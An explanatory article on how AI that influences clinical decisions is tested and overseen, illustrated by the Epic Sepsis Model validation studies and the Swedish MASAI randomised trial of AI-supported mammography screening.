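# Clinical testing and human oversight of AI that influences medical decisions

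## How AI enters clinical decisions, and what testing and oversight mean

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, to help with diagnosis, prevention or treatment. Older versions apply fixed rules, such as a prescribing system that warns a doctor when two drugs interact badly. Many newer ones use machine learning, in which a computer derives a statistical model from the records of past patients and applies it to new patients. Such a model may estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate overnight, or mark a suspicious area on a mammogram. Clinicians now also consult large language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary language.

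AI use is widespread among US doctors, though much of it does not directly involve diagnosis. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors, surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. In its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of those who answered the question reported at least one use of AI in their practice. Its press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, gives a figure of 81%, which includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care (39%), while 17% used AI to help with diagnosis.

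*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of US hospitals had predictive AI running inside their electronic health records in 2024. About 90% of those hospitals used it to predict inpatients' risks or how their condition would progress, and about 45% used it to recommend treatments.

Such software raises three separate questions: whether it predicts accurately, whether the clinician reading its output would notice a mistake, and whether its advice suits the patient's own aims. A system can do well on one and badly on another.

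### From a patient's data to an outcome

A hypothetical 68-year-old man has a chest scan that shows a small spot on one lung. The hospital's software combines the scan with his age and smoking history, estimates a 12% chance of cancer and recommends a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue through a needle. His doctor agrees, a colleague does the biopsy, and some months later the man is better or worse off than he would have been without it.

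Errors can start with the data, since a patient's record may hold the wrong smoking history, or none. A less obvious problem can come from how developers defined disease in the records they used to build the model. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children for infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor urine drainage. The team counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery to relieve an obstruction. Surgery is a sensible proxy (a measurable substitute) for obstruction, but it reflects surgeons' past decisions as well as the state of the kidneys. If surgeons at a hospital operate too readily, a model built from their records can predict their operations very well and still encourage unnecessary surgery.

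The model then makes a prediction, such as a 12% chance of cancer. This means that among 100 patients with similar data, about 12 should have cancer. If the true number is 6 or 25, the model is badly calibrated for these patients. Predicting what usually happens is also different from estimating what a treatment would change. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) points out that most AI systems work from correlations and take no account of causes. A model might find that patients who have biopsies die sooner, only because doctors order biopsies for the patients who worry them most.

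To turn a 12% risk into a recommendation to biopsy, somebody has to choose a threshold, and accuracy alone cannot determine what it should be. Let *p* be the probability of cancer, *B* the benefit of a biopsy to a patient who has cancer, and *H* the harm of one to a patient who does not. A biopsy is worth doing when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*, which rearranges to *p* > *H*/(*H* + *B*). If finding a cancer matters nine times as much as avoiding a needless biopsy, the threshold is 1/10 and the man should have the biopsy. If it matters four times as much, the threshold is 1/5 and he should not. The Toronto team's clinical experts agreed to aim for a threshold that would catch 90% of obstructed kidneys, because a missed obstruction would be particularly harmful. That seems reasonable, but it is a value judgement that the clinicians made for the families.

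The doctor then decides what to do. She may know something that the record lacks, such as a recent pneumonia that could have left the spot. She may also be rushed, or dismiss a correct warning because the last twenty were false. Even after a good decision, the referral can sit unread or the biopsy needle can puncture the lung.

Whoever evaluates the software also has to choose how to measure the outcome. If the man lives two years longer but spends much of that time in hospital, he has gained on one measure and lost on another.

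### Measuring accuracy

As an invented example, suppose 1,000 patients have spots like his, 100 of them have cancer, and a model flags everyone who scores above its threshold.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. If it flags 90 of 100, sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag. If it does not flag 810 of 900, specificity is also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition. In this example, the test flags 90 people with the condition and 90 without it, so the positive predictive value is 90 of 180, or 50%.

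Positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the disease is. If the same model is used on 1,000 people, of whom only 10 have cancer, it flags 9 of those 10 along with 99 healthy people. Sensitivity and specificity are still 90%, but the positive predictive value drops to about 8%. So a model that works tolerably in a specialist clinic can overwhelm a general ward with false alarms.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a model ranks patients and doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a random patient with the condition a higher score than a random patient without it. The patients in the table form 100 × 900 = 90,000 such pairs. If the patient with cancer has the higher score in 85,500 of them, the AUC is 0.95. Random scores would give 0.5. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't detect bad calibration. Halving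 every probability the model produces doesn't change its AUC, but the man's 12% becomes 6%, which is below a 10% threshold.

### The stages of testing

Testing normally begins with retrospective accuracy. Developers run the model on stored records that they kept back while building it, from patients whose diagnosis they already know. Kwong and colleagues kept back a random fifth of their data, and the kidney model had an AUC of 0.90 on it. A result like this shows that the data contain a usable pattern, but it is weak evidence of how the model will perform on next year's patients or at another hospital, because the test records come from the same scanners, staff and working habits as the rest. Real clinics also work under time pressure and with incomplete information, which is why *TRIAGE*, a proposed scheme for assessing medical AI, warns that offline results can substantially overstate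 reliability in use.

External validation tests a model on patients from a place or period not used to build it. It can reveal that the model relies on patterns specific to its original setting. However, a model that succeeds at one outside hospital may still fail at the next. If the test uses old records, they may include results that arrived only after a doctor would have needed the prediction. Clinicians also do not act on the model's output during the test, so its effect on care remains unknown.

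In silent running (also called a "silent trial" or "shadow mode"), the model processes patients' data as they arrive, but nobody treating those patients sees the output. The Toronto team did this from August to December 2020, and the AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than chance. At its chosen threshold, the model flagged every kidney. The team first looked at the patients, who were younger than before and had more obstructions on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85, and after retraining on both sets of patients, the model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial.

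This is a strong argument for silent running, because the failure affected no child's treatment. The repaired model's results still need careful interpretation. In the second trial, 75 of 711 kidneys were obstructed, and the reported sensitivity of 97% and specificity of 54% imply that only about one in five flagged kidneys was obstructed.

Silent evaluations cannot show how people react to the software's findings. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation in which radiologists never saw those findings. This removed the risk that they would defer to a wrong finding, but also made it impossible to measure whether they would. The way silent evaluations are conducted also varies considerably. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and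 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most reported AUC and similar metrics, but far fewer described checking the model's output against what was actually wrong with the patients.

A randomised trial assigns patients, clinicians or whole clinics by chance to a group with the system or a group without it. This makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a later difference to the system together with the people using it. No earlier stage of testing supports that conclusion, which applies only to the outcome the trial measures. For example, finding more tumours with the system shows better detection, but does not establish an effect on patient outcomes such as death, disability or recovery.

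Trials that measure patient outcomes appear to be rare. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for registered trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They found registered trials, randomised or not, for 34 of the 1,357 devices. The main measure was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for patient outcomes in 28 of those trials, and a patient outcome in three. The title claims more than the search can support, because the search relied on public registries and links in FDA summaries and could have missed unregistered trials and manufacturers' private studies. The study also didn't compare these devices with devices that lack AI. Even if the true number of devices tested on patient outcomes is several times higher, it would be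 a small fraction of those on sale.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want developers to run studies of at least 500 patients around the time of authorisation and outcome trials of at least 2,000 afterwards. They acknowledge that software changes quickly, so the manufacturer may have replaced the tested version by the time a trial ends. Cost is another obstacle. *AI as an intervention*, which argues for judging medical AI by its effect on patients, suggests that developers first run a silent trial to measure a more immediate outcome that correlates with the one they care about.

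Monitoring after deployment is the last stage, and the only one that covers the years in which patients, equipment and treatments change. In Chang and colleagues' survey, 79% of hospitals with predictive AI reported some evaluation or monitoring after introducing it, and 58% did so for all or most of their models; 18% did not know. There is much less published evidence. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature up to February 2026 for empirical work on clinical AI after the development stage and found 18 studies, only some of which concerned systems in live use.

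Monitoring a model is difficult because a correct warning can look like a false alarm. The warning may lead a doctor to treat the patient early, which prevents the predicted crisis. Without a comparison group, it is hard to tell whether the model has got worse or its warnings are helping doctors prevent crises.

### Forms of human oversight

Human oversight means the arrangements that let a person understand, review, override or stop an AI system's advice or action. Hospitals can place that person at different points in the process, and the errors the person can catch depend on the point chosen.

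With approval before action, nothing happens to the patient until a clinician agrees. This can prevent harm, which makes it the natural choice for irreversible actions, but the clinician may review only what the system puts forward. In the table above, 180 flagged patients would come to her for approval. The 10 missed cancers are among the 820 unflagged patients, and she cannot catch them unless she reads those scans too. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, describes the clinician in this arrangement as the "final filter" and cautions that the arrangement depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently. They do not always do so, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny.

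Review afterwards means that someone checks decisions, or a sample of them, once the system or the clinician has acted. A reviewer who looks at several hundred cases can see patterns that no single case reveals, such as repeated misses on images from one scanner. The review comes too late for patients the system has already harmed. Small samples also miss rare errors. If one decision in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing none of these errors.

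Clinicians or hospitals can override a system by rejecting its advice or action in one case, or stop it by switching it off for everyone. Either requires somebody to notice the problem and have the time and authority to act on it, and stopping also requires a ward that can still function without the software. It may be unclear who has that authority. Of the hospitals that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 74% named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and a body that is accountable for evaluating a model does not necessarily have the authority to turn it off. As a system's autonomy increases, it does more without waiting for a person, so oversight depends more on later review and on the power to stop the system.

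### Shared decision making

None of this checking establishes whether the man with the lung spot wants a biopsy. In shared decision making, the clinician and patient choose together. The clinician provides the medical evidence on how likely cancer is, what a biopsy involves, and what could happen if they wait. The patient contributes his values, or what he cares about in life and health, and his preferences among the options follow from them.

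Two patients with the same disease can therefore choose differently and both be right. Researchers writing in the Fort Worth Star-Telegram give the example of two patients with back pain whose scans may look the same. One wants to return to physically demanding work as fast as possible, even if that means surgery, while the other will accept a slower recovery to avoid an operation.

The threshold formula shows why this is not a failure of reasoning. A second man might have an identical scan and the same 12% probability. The first man worries about a missed cancer, and finding one matters nine times as much to him as avoiding a needless biopsy. The second looks after his wife at home, dreads hospitals and would rather have another scan in three months, so his ratio is four to one. Their thresholds are 10% and 20%, so the first should have the biopsy and the second should wait. Software with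 one built-in threshold will give one of them the wrong advice, however accurate its probabilities are. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) likewise notes that patients weigh the two risks differently when deciding how to follow up a scan, and that an AI system's calculation does not always include their weighting.

This is harder to do in practice than to calculate. Few people arrive at a clinic with a ratio in mind, the wording of a question can change their answer, and some would rather let the doctor choose. Some refusals may also come from factual mistakes rather than values. A man who turns down a biopsy because he believes that needles make cancer spread may be mistaken about the facts, and his doctor should discuss that belief with him before treating his refusal as a preference.

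## The Epic Sepsis Model, tested after hospitals had adopted it

Hundreds of US hospitals started using the Epic Sepsis Model before researchers at the University of Michigan published a critical evaluation of it in 2021. The model warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in US hospitals. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early tend to do better, so a few hours' warning could matter a great deal. Doctors have no definitive test for sepsis, and its early signs also appear in many patients who don't have it.

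In 2018, Epic Systems released the model inside its electronic health record software, which more than half of US hospitals use. The first version is a logistic regression. It multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk score from 0 to 100. Epic derived the weights from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) lists the kinds of input as demographics, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medication and procedures. The software recalculates the score about every 15 minutes. It does not recommend a treatment.

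Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert and who receives it. Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8, and a committee at Michigan's hospital chose 6. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) describes how alerts worked with a different model, designed for children. When a child's score passed the threshold, an on-screen alert interrupted the nurse's work and prompted clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle", a quick team discussion of the case.

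### What the Michigan test found

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 that random scores would give. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents and other results, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

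At the threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and positive predictive value 12%. The totals in the study give these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Over the study's 319 days, the model flagged about 22 patients a day across the hospital, fewer than three of whom had sepsis during their stay. Another five patients a day developed sepsis without an alert.

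In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, says that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case of sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert. If each evaluation took a nurse 15 minutes, that would be two hours per case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* puts the number at 15 patients, with one alert each. It also reports that staff would need 109 evaluations per case if they re-examined patients every time the score passed 6 to find sepsis that would begin within four hours. At 15 minutes each, those evaluations would take about 27 hours.

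Staff who receive this many false alarms may develop alert fatigue and start dismissing alerts, including correct ones, without looking at them properly. The Michigan study measured the number of alerts and how often they were right, but not how staff responded, so it doesn't show how much alert fatigue resulted.

Doctors would also have learned nothing new from many of the 843 correct alerts. The researchers counted antibiotics as timely if the patient received them before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Doctors treated 660 of the 843 flagged patients on time, leaving 183 whom an alert might have helped. They also treated about 60% of the 1,709 unflagged patients on time, leaving roughly 680 whom they treated late and the model missed. So the model flagged about 21% of the patients who got antibiotics late. The study's abstract gives a lower figure, 7%, because the researchers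 divided 183 by all 2,552 sepsis cases. Even 21% is a poor result for a model that generated 6,971 alerts, or 38 for each late-treated patient it flagged.

### The dispute over thresholds and definitions

Epic replied that the model would probably have identified those 183 patients if used in real time. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before deployment. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich quotes the company as saying a higher threshold would suit doctors and ward nurses.

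The threshold of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more than the two-thirds of sepsis cases it missed at 6. The choice of threshold also can't explain the low AUC, because AUC doesn't depend on a single threshold.

The disagreement about what counts as sepsis is harder to settle. According to Singh, Epic developed the model using cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices vary between hospitals. The Michigan team used a composite of two definitions, one from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and one that combined diagnosis codes with signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Singh said he considered Epic's definition less useful to patients and hospitals, but that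 its analysis wasn't wrong.

The number of sepsis cases depends heavily on the definition used. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. An AUC for sepsis therefore means little unless the definition is given. A weakness of Epic's definition is that it relies on clinicians to recognise sepsis. If a doctor overlooks it for six hours, the definition puts its start six hours late, and a model trained on such cases learns to predict when doctors act rather than when sepsis begins.

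### Predicting what doctors already suspect

A sepsis model can therefore look accurate without being useful. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at ten o'clock and orders antibiotics and a blood culture, which tests for bacteria. The orders enter the patient's record, and at a quarter past ten the model's score rises because medication is one of its inputs. At noon the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. Measured against that time, the model gave almost two hours' warning, but the doctor had already suspected sepsis before the score rose.

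Researchers call this leakage, because the data used to predict the answer already contains information about it. *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for research that uses machine learning, gives the Epic model's use of antibiotics as an input as an example. It also describes a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took blood pressure drugs.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the Epic model's accuracy came from scores recorded after doctors had begun to act. They studied 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They used each patient's highest score up to a cut-off, then moved the cut-off earlier. The last row of the table uses only scores up to the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or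 a lactate test, steps doctors often take when they suspect sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before those criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A positive predictive value of 5% is about what a hospital would get by flagging patients at random, since about 5% of them had sepsis. The cut-off matters so much because, in 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors ordered at least one of these tests or treatments before the patient met the criteria. Blood cultures made the biggest difference of the four, and counting only scores from before the culture order lowered the AUC to 0.53.

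Part of the fall may also come from the earlier cut-off itself, which leaves the model with less data. The cut-off may also skew the comparison, because someone who spends four days in hospital without sepsis has hundreds of chances to record a high score, while someone whose doctor orders a culture after three hours has about a dozen. Ordering a lactate test also doesn't prove that the doctor suspected sepsis. But even if 0.47 is somewhat too low, the result gives little reason to think that this version could alert Michigan's doctors to sepsis they hadn't already considered.

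### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees built in sequence, each correcting errors made by the earlier ones. Hospitals can train it on their own patients' records. It identifies sepsis using the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Sepsis-3 requires both a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. The model's inputs still include medication.

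The new version has clearly performed better than the old one so far. Currey and Tarabichi's 2025 study in one emergency department, summarised by Dutta and colleagues, found an AUC of 0.90 for the new version and 0.77 for the old. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison, covering 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. When the researchers used only scores from before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

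The 2024 finding is also more convincing because a similar test does not make every sepsis model look useless. Dutta and colleagues also ran such a test, in a silent evaluation at the Mass General Brigham hospitals, and reported no significant loss of accuracy. Their results are more mixed than that suggests. Under Sepsis-3, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they excluded scores recorded after the first lactate order, although another measure, which gives more weight to correct alerts, improved.

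The AUC of 0.89 also overstates how well the model works for patients admitted to hospital, for whom the warning matters more. About two-thirds of the visits in Massachusetts were by people who went home from the emergency department, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with sepsis. Among patients whom the emergency department admitted, the AUC was 0.75.

False alarms remain common. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold at each health system so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Michigan had the lowest percentage, so its staff would still examine about eight patients for every case, as with the old model, but they would find a larger share of the cases. If staff checked for sepsis within 12 hours after every high score, they would need between 21 and 35 evaluations per case. A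 hospital can silence repeat alerts for eight hours, which interrupts nurses less often but doesn't make any alert more accurate.

The AUC also depends on whether researchers evaluate the model by patient or by prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* points out that many researchers evaluate sepsis models by patient, for example using each patient's highest score. The range of 0.82 to 0.92 comes from this method. When Wong, Currey and colleagues judged each prediction separately, by whether sepsis began within 12 hours, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.85. Evaluating by patient suits a hospital that wants a daily watchlist, while evaluating by prediction is closer to what a nurse faces when deciding whether to act immediately on an alert.

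Epic also advises hospitals to disregard the new model's scores in the first hour of a patient's stay if no blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria for sepsis within that hour without a blood count, so the study excluded them. The model could not have warned reliably about these patients.

### Whether the warnings save lives

These accuracy figures don't establish that patients live longer, though some evidence on the original version of the model suggests they might. Cull and colleagues compared sepsis patients before and after the introduction of an alert based on that version. The odds of dying in hospital were 44% lower afterwards, as Dutta and colleagues report. Epic has also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the company's system with a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. The two studies may describe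 the same patients, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.

A 44% reduction in odds would be a very large effect. If 15% of sepsis patients died before the alert, about 9% would die after it. But a before-and-after study can show such a fall even if the alert saves no one. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 sepsis patients a year and 150 die. An alert makes staff look harder for sepsis, and they start recording mild cases they would previously have treated as ordinary infections. If they record 667 more patients, all of whom survive, the death rate falls to 9% while the number of deaths stays the same. That would be a big increase in recorded cases, so this may not explain the whole difference. However, Cull and colleagues identified patients by billing codes, which makes this problem more likely. Hospitals that introduce alerts also often improve other parts of sepsis care at the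 same time.

The study is therefore weak evidence that the alert saved lives, but it does give a reason not to judge the model by AUC alone. An alert with mediocre accuracy could still help if it made staff check patients more often. A randomised trial could test whether the alert itself saved lives. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a randomised project from 2022 that tested a sepsis warning for emergency doctors and pharmacists, and reported faster antibiotics. Random assignment makes that good evidence of a change in treatment, though faster antibiotics do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. Neither of the large 2026 validations measured an effect on mortality.

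### Checking the model after launch

A hospital's good first-year results with a model may not last, because the model's accuracy can change when the hospital starts admitting sicker patients, changes its laboratory equipment or treats an illness differently. This is called performance drift. Sepsis alerts can also affect the records that hospitals use to check the model. An automated version of Sepsis-3 counts an infection only if a clinician orders a culture and antibiotics. If an alert persuades a doctor to order both for a patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause, the record may show sepsis and the alert will appear correct.

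Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for signs of this and found that recorded sepsis rates had not changed after the new version went live. Dutta and colleagues tracked accuracy weekly and found no drift. But their study lasted less than six months, and it could not detect drift that arises when people respond to alerts, because clinicians could not see the scores.

Hospitals also need to check the model locally because its accuracy varies widely between hospitals. The score needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Georgia, so a hospital that copied Emory's threshold could miss many patients that a lower threshold would catch. The old version's accuracy also varied. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where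 more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

*The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019) reproduces a one-page sheet for Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's hospitals. The sheet sensibly instructs users to test the model on their own incoming patients before relying on it, and to stop using it if its performance deteriorates.

Citing a 2025 survey, Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally. Most hospitals in Chang and colleagues' survey reported monitoring, but this can mean anything from a full validation to a look at the number of alerts. Little of this work is published. TechTarget reports that a review by researchers at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York, found 22 external validations of Epic's prediction tools between January 2018 and August 2025, covering 34 sites. By August 2025, 731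 hospitals were using just one of these tools, the new sepsis model. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one, despite years of published evidence against it.

Some hospitals may lack the staff to do these checks. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to employ data scientists for this work, and warned that more complex models could make local validation impossible. Small hospitals also have too few sepsis cases to measure the model's sensitivity precisely. The two small "critical access" hospitals in the Massachusetts study together had 102 cases in five and a half months, or about 50 each. If one of them found that the model caught 30 of 50 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. The hospital might need several years of data to distinguish a real ten-point fall in sensitivity from chance, and by then Epic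 could have replaced the model.

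## Mammography screening in Sweden, with AI tested against two human readers

AI for reading mammograms was rigorously tested at an earlier stage of adoption than the Epic Sepsis Model was. Swedish researchers ran the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) when only some screening programmes were using such AI. They randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to breast screening with or without an AI system, to find out whether one radiologist with AI could safely do most of the work that normally takes two.

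### One reader or two

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each one, as European guidelines recommend. In the region around Malmö, where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see what the first decided. They can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 people than single reading. This modest gain takes twice the work, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

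Half the women in the trial had standard double reading. For the other half, Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, analysed the images first and gave each woman's scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists saw the score from the start. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans scored 8 or higher, but the marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images without them and then turned them on.

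The program labelled about 1% of scans as extra high risk, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist always made the final decision. The program failed to produce a score for 0.7% of scans, and the clinic used standard reading for those.

The first report by Lång and colleagues covers about 40,000 women in the AI group and gives the number of cancers found at each level of risk:

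| Risk score | Radiologists | Marks available | Scans | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | No | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | Yes | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | Yes | 2,875 | 208 |

The 7% of scans that scored 10 contained 85% of the cancers the radiologists found, so it makes sense to concentrate second readings on those scans.

### Detection and workload

The clinic's image system assigned each woman to a group at random after her mammogram, and 172 of the 106,106 women who attended opted out. The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women because single reading might miss cancers. They could have halted the trial if the AI group's cancer detection rate had fallen to 3 per 1,000. The rate was 6.1 per 1,000 in the AI group and 5.1 per 1,000 with standard reading.

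Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, give the results for all 105,934 randomised women, less 19 whom they excluded:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
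| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The detection rate was 29% higher with AI, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true effects compatible with the data) of 9% to 51%. False positives hardly changed, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. Nobody timed the readings, but at 50 scans an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, this would save about 970 hours.

### Overdiagnosis

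Finding 76 more cancers does not necessarily benefit the women, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Detecting such a tumour is called overdiagnosis. Doctors generally can't distinguish these tumours from dangerous ones (New Statesman, 2026), so they treat both equally aggressively. A 72-year-old who would have died of heart disease at 80 without noticing her tumour may have unnecessary surgery and radiotherapy, and believe that screening saved her life.

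Researchers disagree widely about how often overdiagnosis happens. Chaltiel and Hill, in *Estimations of overdiagnosis in breast cancer screening vary between 0% and over 50%*, find that studies following individual women give low figures. A critic replied in the same journal that low figures leave a large excess of cancers in screened populations unexplained. Overdiagnosis is hard to estimate partly because screening also finds dangerous cancers years early, which produces an excess at first even if all of them would eventually have caused symptoms.

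Of the 76 extra cancers in the Swedish trial, 53 were invasive and 23 were in situ, meaning that the abnormal cells had not spread from where they began. Hernström and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that both groups had the same number of low-grade cancers of the milk ducts, three each, since these are the in situ cancers most likely to be harmless. That is fair, but the invasive cancers are less reassuring, because radiologists found 100 of grade I, the least aggressive grade, with AI and 67 without it. That difference accounts for 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers.

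The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is weak evidence, because a harmless tumour can have the same features as a dangerous one caught early. The results for triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type that lacks the usual drug targets, are more encouraging. Radiologists found 16 with AI and 6 without, though these numbers are small.

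### Why the trial counted interval cancers

An interval cancer is a breast cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. These cancers usually come to light through symptoms, so few of them are overdiagnosed, and they tend to have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Their number should fall if AI helps radiologists find dangerous tumours sooner, but not if it only helps them find more harmless ones. It should rise if single readers overlook cancers that a second reader would have caught. The researchers therefore made the interval cancer rate the trial's primary outcome.

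Better reading can't prevent all interval cancers. For *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), Subelack, Morant and colleagues had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 31% and nothing abnormal in the other 69%.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cancers against 93. The AI group had 76 more cancers detected at screening, but only about 11 fewer between screenings. If both differences are real, the other 65 or so were cancers that would have surfaced more than two years later, or never. Comparing the two groups over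 later screening rounds could help to separate these possibilities, because the control group's total should gradually catch up if the AI mostly found dangerous cancers early.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity was 73.8% in the control group and 80.5% in the AI group, while specificity was 98.5% in both. They calculated sensitivity by dividing the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers, so overdiagnosis increases it. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the control group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detections, and it doesn't show whether those detections helped patients.

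### What a non-inferiority result establishes

A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin the researchers set in advance. In MASAI, the margin was a 20% higher rate of interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Since the upper limit of 18% is below the 20% margin, the AI-supported method was non-inferior.

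The result doesn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes no change and even a moderate increase. A radiologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) calls the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement, which claims more than the trial can support. Interval cancers with worse features were also less common with AI, including those larger than 20 mm (38 in the AI group and 48 in the control group). Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive, and chance could explain them.

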